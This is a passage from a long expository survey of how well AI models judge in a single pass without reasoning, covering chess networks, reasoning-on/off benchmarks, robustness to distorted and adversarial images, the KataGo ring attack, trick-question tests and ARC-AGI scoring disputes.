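In fast games on Lichess, the network earned an Elo rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level on that site, but only 2299 against other programs. On the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, a lead of 230 points corresponds to winning about 79% of games. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap: people resign lost positions that programs play on, the two groups rarely meet and so their ratings aren't comparable, and programs exploit the network's occasional blunders more reliably.

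Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think the evidence does not support the label "grandmaster". Online ratings run well above in-person tournament ratings, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games. *CHSM8* (2026) rated the three published sizes of the network against Stockfish at between 2403 and 2584, and the largest was not the strongest, so "master" seems a safer description.

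Some of the network's weaknesses come from its inputs and training. It receives only the current position, so it cannot detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. The training data also gave every forced checkmate the same value, 100%, whether it took three moves or ten, so in a won position the network may rate many moves as equally good and fail to finish the game. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when the network rated all five as almost certain to win, so the network had some help from search in its games on Lichess. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) adds that the network's play drops towards amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places.

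Search can still make a network much stronger. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) rates one network at 1,658 when it plays straight from its policy and at 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, which takes under five seconds. With that gap, the version without search would almost never take a point. The returns diminish, and the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. Another network, tested in *CHSM8*, gained about 310 points from its own search. Quick judgement and search also improve each other. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a network built to be strong without search also strengthened the full Leela Chess Zero program, which then outperformed fields including Stockfish in several elite computer tournaments.

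A network that plays without search may still do more than recognise patterns, because the layers of a single forward pass can carry out several steps of calculation. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that Leela's networks internally represent good moves from later in a line of play. They also describe research in which the middle layers often find a puzzle's winning move, but the final layer replaces it with a safer one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes this as learned priors overriding look-ahead. In Miłosz and colleagues' own tests, the network ranked the right move second in 71% of the puzzles it failed to solve. Such play is fast and has no explicit steps, so it counts as intuition in the functional sense, but it may involve more than the recognition Simon described.

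Miłosz and colleagues also trained one version of the model only on chess puzzles. It made the largest tactical gains in their study, but its playing strength fell by roughly 260 points. A test of isolated problems may therefore be a poor measure of how well a model judges over a whole game.

### Tempting wrong answers

In psychology, a cognitive reflection test is a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer, which a short check would rule out. In the bat-and-ball problem, for example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. When asked for the price of the ball, people tend to think of 10 cents before the correct answer, 5 cents. These tests are useful for seeing whether a model's first response is sound.

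In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues gave puzzles like this to successive OpenAI models. Among the early models, the larger and more fluent ones gave more of the tempting wrong answers, most clearly GPT-3. The ChatGPT models that followed mostly answered correctly. They often wrote out their reasoning, but they remained accurate when the researchers prevented this, so their immediate answers had improved too. De Neys found something similar in people. Those who ended up with the right answer had usually thought of it immediately. However, a right answer to the original bat-and-ball puzzle is now weak evidence, because the puzzle and its solution are widely available online.

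Newer models still gain from reasoning on some simple tasks. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to count how often a letter occurs in a word. Accuracy was 80.3% with reasoning switched off and 99.3% with it set to high. Most of the gain came on invented words, for which the models could not have memorised the answer. The test had only five items, each repeated 100 times per setting.

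Their main experiment tested whether reasoning also protects models from outside influence. The researchers ran the six models as 3,600 agents, meaning models set up to act, in this case by operating a web browser. Each agent shopped in a simulated online grocery and chose one of two products in each of six categories. For some agents, the shop had already selected one of the two. For others, a label said that one product had the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product was preselected or labelled, so an agent that ignored the preselection or label would choose that product about half the time.

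Without reasoning, agents kept the preselected product 92% of the time. With high reasoning, they kept it 86% of the time. The satisfaction label had a stronger effect, and reasoning slightly increased how often agents chose the labelled product, from 96% to 98%. Results varied widely between models. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, reasoning cut acceptance of the preselected product from 84% to 48%, which is close to chance. In GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning raised the rate of choosing the labelled product from 91% to 99%.

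Halimeh and colleagues interpret this to mean that reasoning changes which influences work on a model without making it more robust overall. That description seems right, but the models weren't clearly wrong to follow the nudges. The bat-and-ball problem has a correct answer, whereas a shopper with no preference loses little by keeping the preselected milk, and a satisfaction rating is some evidence of quality. A test of discernment would need products that differ in a way the user cares about, with the nudge favoring the worse one.

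### Models that return probabilities in one pass

In 2026 several companies released models that judge in a single forward pass. The best known is TypeSafe AI's Jev, and OpenAI and Microsoft have released similar products. Like Bongard, Jev takes a description of a situation and returns a probability for each possible answer, without writing any text.

An ordinary language model can do a version of this. The examiner labels the options A, B and C, runs the network once up to the point where the answer would begin, and compares the probabilities it gives to the three letters. These probabilities can be far too extreme. Chen and colleagues found that Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, gave its chosen option a probability of at least 99.9% on 87% of questions, though only about 74% of its answers were correct.

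Developers can instead train a model specifically for such judgements. TypeSafe has not published Jev's full design, but Ding and colleagues describe in detail how they built Bongard. They work for the company AgentBull and ran most of the tests of Bongard themselves.

Bongard has an encoder and a decoder, both adapted from a Google language model. The encoder reads the description of the situation as a whole, so what it computes for each word can depend on the words after it as well as those before it. The decoder then processes each question and its options, drawing on the encoder's output. It produces a list of numbers h for each option and another list g for the question as a whole. A small final component, called the judgement head, turns these into a score:

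score of an option = w·h + (A h)·(B g) ÷ 16

Training sets the values of w, A and B. The first term scores the option itself, and the second scores how well it fits the whole question. The head then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The encoder reads the situation only once, so 32 questions about it take 221 milliseconds together, compared with 1.16 seconds if sent separately.

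The training had three stages.

Bongard learned from 27 million judgements with known or estimated answers. Some examples came in pairs that differed either in a relevant fact, which changed the answer, or in an irrelevant one, which didn't. These pairs directly train one part of discernment, the ability to pick out what matters.

The developers trained Bongard to produce similar internal numbers for inputs that belong together, such as an image and a description of its content. Accuracy on reworded questions rose from 75.7% to 85.9% during this stage, but the stage also included extra practice on such questions, and a short controlled run did not show that the matching training improved decisions. Calibration on outside tests got slightly worse.

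Bongard's developers trained it to judge the consequences of actions in 29 simulated environments, including games and business simulators. A program tried every legal action from a given state and recorded or calculated the probability of each outcome. The developers trained Bongard to predict these probabilities, using a proper scoring rule. Its accuracy on a fixed set of questions from these environments rose from 50.6% to 64.8%. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they have not directly tested whether Bongard can judge consequences in environments it never trained on.

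This last stage supplies the regular cues and clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein say human intuition requires. The finished model answered 78% of 23,900 questions correctly on DecisionBench, a public test, ranking fourth of 61 systems, while Jev scored 72%. Bongard did less well against Jev on 24 other tests. It led on six and was within three points of Jev on nine, and Jev led by more than three points on the remaining nine. Bongard also tends to accept a wrong worked solution as correct.

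Bongard's record in the board game Othello suggests how well a model can judge in one pass. The game software described each legal move, including the replies it would allow, and Bongard chose one. It won 24 of 32 games against a greedy opponent, but only 4 of 32 against one that looked two moves ahead.

### Fast and slow models on the same questions

System1-Arena, Chen and colleagues' benchmark, compares 30 models on the same decisions. Bongard is not among them. The benchmark has 92,125 questions from 268 public sources, and the correct answers come from test runs, experts, resolved events and existing labels. The main comparison uses 78,362 non-agentic questions, which ask for a judgement about a fixed input. The benchmark also has models act in simulated environments, where each decision changes the next situation.

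On the non-agentic questions, Jev got 72.6% right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 81.1%, the highest score. The researchers could not switch off Opus's reasoning, so they used its lowest setting, at which it wrote an average of 132 tokens per request. Opus cost $10.38 per 1,000 requests and typically took 2.3 seconds per request, while Jev cost 5 cents and took 0.3 seconds. Opus also gave better probabilities, with a Brier score of 0.232 on a scale from 0 to 2, against 0.349 for Jev. But Jev beat GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI language model, on accuracy and Brier score.

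Jev and Opus differ in much more than reasoning, so the gap between them can't show what reasoning contributes. GPT-6 Sol is a useful third case because it ran with reasoning switched off and wrote only its probabilities. Writing them takes more than one forward pass, but the model writes out no intermediate steps.

| Kind of question | Jev (one pass) | GPT-6 Sol (no written reasoning) | Claude Opus 5.5 (brief reasoning) |
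|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and moderation | 86.7% | 90.7% | 86.2% |
| Finding relevant documents | 77.0% | 77.6% | 78.8% |
| Dialogue | 73.2% | 75.7% | 76.5% |
| Sorting texts into categories | 73.0% | 78.0% | 79.7% |
| Knowledge | 81.9% | 84.6% | 91.6% |
| Code | 65.9% | 74.2% | 82.0% |
| Structured data | 78.7% | 87.9% | 95.2% |
| Forecasting | 44.1% | 53.3% | 61.6% |
| All non-agentic questions | 72.6% | 77.4% | 81.1% |

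GPT-6 Sol closes more than half of the gap between Jev and Opus without writing any reasoning. It also matches Grok 4.7, which scored 77.5% and wrote 765 tokens per request. A strong model's immediate judgement can therefore be better than a fast specialist's and as good as some models' reasoned answers.

The cleanest evidence on reasoning comes from testing the same model with and without it. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, scored 70.2% without reasoning and 75.6% when it could write up to 2,048 tokens. But its average confidence rose from 81% to 97%, well above its accuracy, and its Brier score, which measures the error in its probabilities, worsened from 0.391 to 0.430. A little reasoning can also reduce accuracy. Another open model, DiffusionGemma, fell from 69.7% to 56.3% with a limit of 128 tokens.

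Forecasting was the hardest subject for 25 of the 29 models with non-agentic results. In one task, models predict which of three energy commodities will rise most in price over 90 days. The best one-pass model, OpenAI's, reached 48.3%. The low scores partly reflect how unpredictable such events are, since even Opus got nearly four in ten wrong.

Chen and colleagues did not test people on these questions, so the scores can rank models but can't show whether any of them judges as well as a person. Many of the sources are public and several years old, so some questions may have been in the models' training data.

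### From single decisions to long tasks

Choosing single steps well did not guarantee success in long tasks such as web shopping, coding and games. Jev, the open model Qwen3.5-9B and a one-pass model called Decision-2.0-Vega-27B each chose correctly on 67.8% of single steps taken from recorded tasks. On whole tasks, Jev succeeded 17.4% of the time, Qwen3.5-9B 5.7% and Decision-2.0-Vega-27B 26.5%. The best open model, Gemma-4-31B, succeeded 32.9% of the time, and the four small one-pass models succeeded at most 3.1% of the time.

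Chen and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate. If a task needs ten correct decisions in a row, a model that gets each one right 95% of the time will finish about 60% of tasks, and at 90% it will finish only 35%. This can't be the whole explanation, because models with equal accuracy on single steps had very different success rates. A recorded step starts from a situation somebody else reached, but in a live task a model has to deal with the results of its own mistakes, and some models may recover better than others.

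Gemma-4-31B did better than the small models on long tasks although, like them, it ran without written reasoning, so its lead must come from something else, such as its size or training. There is weak evidence that reasoning helps. The open model gpt-oss-20b, which always writes some reasoning, was slightly less accurate than Jev on single steps but finished 24.7% of tasks against Jev's 17.4%. However, these are different models, and Opus has no score on the long tasks, so it is unknown how much reasoning would help the strongest models there.

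Models lose the least accuracy without written reasoning when the input already contains the decisive cues, as in spotting harmful content, finding a relevant document or choosing a sound chess move in an ordinary position. They lose more when the answer depends on intermediate results, as in code, structured data and counting letters in an invented word. Even then, a strong model's immediate answer is often right, so written reasoning mostly improves judgements the model can already make without it.

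## Do models hold up when familiar tasks are altered?

A model may judge ordinary inputs well in a single pass and still fail when someone changes them in a way that should make no difference. Researchers have run such tests longest on photographs, because they can distort a picture by an exact amount and show the same picture to people.

### Distorted photographs

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three leading image networks on twelve kinds of alteration, including noise, blur and rotation. Both sorted pictures into 16 categories, such as dog, chair and truck. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise that cut short further processing. This made their judgement roughly comparable to a network's single forward pass.

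People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People did better on every other alteration, by a wide margin for noise, blur and rotation. One network, ResNet-152, labelled almost every very noisy picture a bottle.

The team then trained new networks on distorted pictures. These networks beat people on the distortion they were trained on, but the skill did not carry over to other distortions. A network trained on pictures with random black and white specks did no better than chance on pictures with a different grainy noise, though the two look much alike to people.

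By 2021 models had mostly caught up with people. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, and the best models matched or beat people on most of them. More training data helped more than any change in design. Some of the improved models had learned from hundreds of millions of pictures rather than the usual one million or so, which made it unclear whether they had become better at handling strange pictures or had just seen more kinds of picture.

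Li and colleagues built the LAION-C test in 2025 to separate these explanations. It uses six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web, each at five strengths. The 19 students who took the test practised on other distortions first, so that they wouldn't get used to the ones in the test. Each student then judged 300 pictures with one distortion and 300 with another. About six students therefore judged each distortion, and the "best person" below is the best of that group.

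| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: other pictures of similar colour replace each tile | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched: strips and colours shift sideways | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines: short coloured lines replace the picture | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Stickers: small patches of other pictures cover it | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
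| Geometric shapes: circles, squares and stars cover it | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard: squares become lighter or darker | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |

The best person still did better than the best model on mosaics, about as well on glitched pictures, and slightly worse on vertical lines, although people beat every model when the line distortion was strongest. On the other three distortions, the best models did far better.

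The last column combines several models. EVA-G, which had the highest overall score, averaged 67.5%, compared with 47.0% for the average person. But it scored slightly below the average person on mosaics and about the same on glitched pictures.

Some of the models' lead may come from using the background. The strongest sticker setting hides about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models used what was visible around it. A strip of water is real evidence that a hidden object is a boat, but relying on the background would mislead a model if the boat were in a car park.

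Despite the low scores, the distorted pictures contained a lot of usable information that both people and ordinary models had missed. When one model was trained further on the distortions themselves, its accuracy on vertical lines rose from 51% to 94%.

On LAION-C, the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.1% and 50.2%. Both are now well out of date, but *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) shows that newer commercial models still fail on some very plain pictures. It tested four vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, by asking them which way each symbol on an eye chart pointed.

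In their fast modes, the models' accuracy ranged from 43% for Gemini to 97% for GPT. On a chart where every symbol pointed up, GPT was nearly perfect, but Claude and Gemini scored about 0%. Random guessing would have scored higher, so these two models must have favoured other directions. When wrong, Claude mostly answered "down" and Gemini mostly answered "right". Longer reasoning raised Gemini's overall accuracy only to 64%.

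### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Two observers can have the same score but fail on different pictures. Error consistency measures how much their failures coincide, with 0 meaning that they agree only as often as chance predicts. Raw agreement can mislead because it is high whenever both observers are accurate. If two people each get 95 out of 100 pictures right, they will both be right on at least 90, even if they never miss the same one. In that case their error consistency would be about −0.05, compared with 1 if they missed exactly the same five pictures.

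On LAION-C, error consistency between models and people was about 0.45 at most. Only one person judged each altered picture, so the data don't show how consistent people are with one another. Without that comparison, it is hard to say whether 0.45 is low.

Xu and colleagues could make the comparison because they used the 2021 pictures, which several people had judged. People's mistakes matched other people's more closely than almost any model's did, and no model came near the human level overall. Models trained on pictures together with text came closest. Convolutional networks, an older design built around local patterns, resembled people fairly well on mild distortions, but under strong blur or noise their error consistency with people fell almost to zero. People themselves did no better than chance in 11 of the 65 conditions.

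The models in that study were mostly several years old. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models, including recent ones, on 80 filled silhouettes, where outline was the only clue. Thirty-four were more accurate than people. Four of those, led by Claude Opus 4.6, also matched human error consistency, meaning that their mistakes overlapped with people's as much as people's mistakes overlap with one another's. The other 30 typically reached about 78% of that level. Eighty pictures are too few to rank the leaders reliably, but the result suggests that a model can be more accurate than people and still make similar mistakes.

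Models that did well on silhouettes were not necessarily humanlike on other tasks. The same 45 models also had to pick the odd one out among colours and among objects, and to count the colours in a chart. A model's rank on one task did not reliably predict its rank on another.

Mistakes can also differ in direction. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) reanalyzed the 2018 data by counting how often each category was mistaken for each of the others. An observer who takes cats for dogs more often than dogs for cats has a directional bias. People had this kind of bias in 71% of category pairs and networks in 54%, but the networks' biases were more than three times as strong. People's errors were spread thinly, while the networks' errors were concentrated in a few categories, as ResNet-152's were with bottles.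 Training on distorted pictures could weaken the networks' biases but didn't spread them out as in people.

How much this matters is debatable. Errors unlike a person's can be an advantage, since a second reader of X-rays is most useful if its mistakes differ from the first reader's. But as Xu and colleagues point out, people can predict humanlike mistakes more easily. A doctor knows roughly which scans would confuse a colleague and can check those, but has little reason to check the easy-looking scans that a model might get wrong.

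### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make a model answer wrongly. In a picture, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. An attacker can find such a change by adapting the method used to train the network, so that it adjusts the picture to increase the error instead of adjusting the network's numbers to reduce it.

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2015 that such attacks work partly because tiny effects add up. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers. A simple model might scale each number to between 0 and 1, multiply it by 0.01 or −0.01, and add up the results. If an attacker shifts every number by 4 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, always in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by about 24. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change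 the total by about 0.06.

Real networks are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in roughly this way. That is why a network can cope with visible random noise and still fail on a much fainter pattern chosen to mislead it. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offered another explanation, that some faint patterns predict the right label in the training pictures. A network can learn to rely on these patterns even though people cannot see them, and an attacker can then change them without changing the object.

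The main defence is adversarial training. At each training step, a program searches for the most damaging small change to a picture, and the network learns to classify the changed version correctly. This helps but doesn't solve the problem. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues examined four strong networks trained this way in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). The best of them classified 79.7% of ordinary pictures correctly, and 62.3% when an attacker could shift each pixel value by up to 4 steps.

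In the 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues found that the more strongly they protected a network against attacks, the worse it coped with ordinary distortions. Turning a picture by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. But the protected networks also relied more on shape and less on texture, which is closer to how people recognise objects.

Reznik and colleagues tested whether adversarial training makes networks judge pictures as people do. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of the four networks confidently disagreed. For instance, one network labeled a picture "lion" and the other labeled it "race car". Ten people then chose between the two labels for each picture.

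Each of the four networks matched people's answers about half the time. Much of this result follows from the design. When two networks disagree on every picture, each human answer matches exactly one of them, so their average agreement with people must be 50%. One network could still have matched people's answers much more often than the others, but none did.

A fairer comparison uses 17 other adversarially trained networks that had no part in producing the pictures. They agreed with individual people on 67.3% of judgements, while people agreed with one another on 81.3%. Guessing would give 50%. The gap is real, but the pictures came from a search for weak points in very similar networks. Nobody can run the same search on a person's visual system, so people may have weak points that these experiments cannot find.

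### An unusual strategy in Go

Attacks of this kind also work against programs that search ahead. KataGo is a Go program that combines quick evaluations with search, as AlphaGo did, and plays far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could easily beat it, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes.

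In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The best-known attack leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounds it. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attacker could still win even when KataGo took up to ten million search steps per move. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help, so the weakness was not limited to one program.

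Kahneman and Klein's conditions probably explain this failure. Go is perfectly regular, but KataGo learned mainly from games against itself, in which such rings were probably rare, so it had little practice with feedback on these positions. Its search then relied on the mistaken evaluations.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The developers then added positions from that attacker and from another one, which got KataGo to give away two stones. A further attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo took 65,536 search steps per move.

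The defence made attacks less successful but didn't end them. Little seems to have been published since, so it is unclear whether today's KataGo has the same weakness. A professional who lost this way would probably recognise the ring next time, but KataGo does not learn between games, and even after retraining it lost to a variation on the same attack.

### Reworded problems and trick questions

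To test language models on altered tasks, researchers usually change a problem's surface details and keep the reasoning the same. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates, which they called GSM-Symbolic, and generated new versions with different names and numbers. Most of the models they tested scored lower on the new versions than on the originals.

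A second test added irrelevant facts to the problems. In one, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Facts like this cut accuracy by up to 65%. These results showed that the models of the time had poor discernment, but those models are now several generations old.

SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning, shows more clearly what has changed. Its questions concern space, time and social situations, and many are trick questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, there are 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five attempts at each question. Nine people with no special training averaged 83.7%.

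When SimpleBench appeared, OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest, with 41.7%. By November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4%, according to SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*. Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with 81.9%, Doroshenko reported in a newsletter on benchmark results. By September two models had passed the human average. *SimpleBench* (2026), a copy of the leaderboard published by the web-browser company Tabbit, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%.

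The human average is a rough estimate, based on 225 answers, 25 from each of nine people. Chance alone could move that average by about 5 points either way, so the best models' 3-point lead doesn't show that they are ahead of people in general, only that they are no longer clearly behind. Models also receive an instruction to pick the "most realistic answer", which may help them avoid tricks. The people got about one question in six wrong, even though the questions were written to be easy for ordinary adults.

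Models with high average scores can still fail on some variations of a task. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 simple prompts in groups of four close variations on one task. In one prompt, the model must say how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but they averaged only 85.8% on a stricter score that requires consistent success across a group.

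Occasional slips would account for most of that drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, will get four prompts in a row right about 89% of the time. This seems to differ from the GSM-Symbolic results, where particular changes reliably caused errors. People also make careless mistakes when counting mugs, so the models' results are best compared with how often a person gets all four right. Of the remaining errors, 73% involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text and symbols.

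## Can models handle problems of a kind they have not seen?

Recognising a distorted photograph or solving a reworded sum is still a kind of task that a model has practised many times. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at practised tasks is weak evidence of intelligence, because enough training data can produce skill at almost any task. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On this definition, a program that masters chess after 100 games is more intelligent than one that needs 100 million, even if they end up playing equally well. The definition also allows for the knowledge each system started with and how far the new task differs from earlier ones.

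*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that learning efficiency is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one sign of it. Unfamiliar problems are a useful test either way, because if intuition is recognition, as Simon thought, it should fail where a system has no stored patterns to recognise, leaving the system to notice what matters and work out the rest.

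### Coloured grids

Chollet's paper introduced a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one public puzzle, the first grid of each pair has green lines on a black background. In the second grid, every area that the lines completely enclose is yellow, while areas with a gap in their border stay black. The rule requires only ideas such as "inside" and "connected". Each puzzle has a different rule, so remembering old solutions doesn't help.

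People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests. Programs did poorly for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations, and much larger language models brought little improvement. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3-preview, an early reasoning model, scored over 75%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. The foundation reports that language models that answered without reasoning still did badly on these puzzles in March 2026. Reasoning seems to matter much more on these puzzles than on the mostly familiar kinds of question in System1-Arena.

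ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but combines several rules in one puzzle, and people need about five minutes to solve each one. The winning competition entry scored 24% that year. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%. The foundation released these results on 4 December.

By then the puzzles were probably no longer a new kind of problem for the models. A model receives each grid as numbers that stand for colours. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt didn't mention ARC or give the colour code, yet the model's written reasoning correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The foundation concludes that ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. It also describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and check the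 solutions, and then train a model on the reasoning. Each hidden test puzzle would still be new, but the model would have practised on thousands like it.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo button and, in some games, a click on any cell. The prompt for models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and includes no explanation of what the objects are or what counts as winning. Nothing on the screen changes until the player acts, so fast reactions do not help.

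In a game code-named ls20, the player discovers that four keys move a small block through a maze. Stepping on a certain tile changes an icon elsewhere on the screen. The player has to notice the change and work out that the exit opens only when the icon matches the symbol on it. Each move uses up part of a limited supply, and the player loses one of three lives when it runs out. Later levels add obstacles and more ways to change the icon. Six of the 13 people who tried ls20 finished all seven levels.

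The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". To keep the games distinct, they checked whether one program could solve two of them in less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. If so, the games were probably too similar. They also aimed for levels that random play would solve at most once in 10,000 tries, though they allowed easier opening levels. Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder, and the designers deliberately made them unlike the public ones.

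### Scoring by actions

The benchmark measures how efficiently a player learns by counting actions, including those spent finding out how the game works. For each level a model completes,

level score = (actions in the human baseline ÷ actions the model took)², up to a maximum of 115%

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1. A model that matches the baseline on the first three levels of a six-level game and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6), or 29%. The score for a whole game can't exceed 100%.

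The baseline comes from about 500 members of the public who played at a testing centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the procedure. Participants received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved, and had one attempt at each game. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

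That is what the foundation means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games. Individual people finished only 145 of their 342 attempts (42%) on the public games.

The baseline for each level was originally the second-best player's number of actions, but this depended too much on luck. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly, and the wrong choice could put the shortest solution out of reach. The foundation therefore switched to the median player's number of actions. It also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115% so that one weak level wouldn't spoil an otherwise excellent game. Together, the changes raised the scores of people and models by only about half a percentage point.

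But the median covers only the people who completed the level, and few complete the hard ones. A score of 100% means keeping up with such players on every level of every game, which is well beyond a typical person. Using the foundation's records, OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

### From under 1% to nearly 100%

At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In April, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 soon reached 30.2%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness that uses OpenAI's settings for managing memory. By December several models had similar results.

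| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Developer's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

With OpenAI's settings, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Models that understood how a game worked generally played it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more trial and error than people, even once they could finish the games.

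Astra may have used fewer actions than people partly because of the incentives. The people were paid per game solved in a limited time, so they had good reason to press keys and see what happened. Astra could think for as long as it liked between moves without lowering its score, though this cost money. The 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 hidden games in that part of the test. The foundation paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

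### Whose memory counts

The 37-point gap between Astra's two scores comes from the software around the model. OpenAI had pointed out this problem in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

GPT-5.6 Sol writes private reasoning before each move. The standard harness deleted that reasoning after the move, so the model had to interpret the game again every turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. One screen takes at least 4,096 characters, so at most about 42 screens fit, but some levels take a person around 50 moves.

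OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The other, called compaction, summarises the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with Opus 5's 30.2%. But Opus seems to have got that score on the harder hidden games, where Sol scored 7.8% with the old settings, so the comparison is probably too favourable to Sol.

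Chollet replied that a harness should not be custom-made for the test or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer can use, as long as the developer reports them and the cost. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score.

The foundation had reasons for being strict. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness for three of the public games, and the foundation tried it on the others. On a variant of one game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, Opus scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation took this as proof that such harnesses don't carry over to new games and mostly measure their designers' ingenuity. That seems right about the second game, but the first result also suggests that Opus 4.6 already had much of the ability it needed and couldn't use it under the standard conditions.

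OpenAI's settings seem fairer for a comparison with people, because the human testers could remember what had happened on earlier moves. The standard harness still tests how well a model chooses what to write down for later, but the testers did not face that task. But the testers also had no scratch pad and could not run code, so a harness that lets a model write programs gives it tools they lacked.

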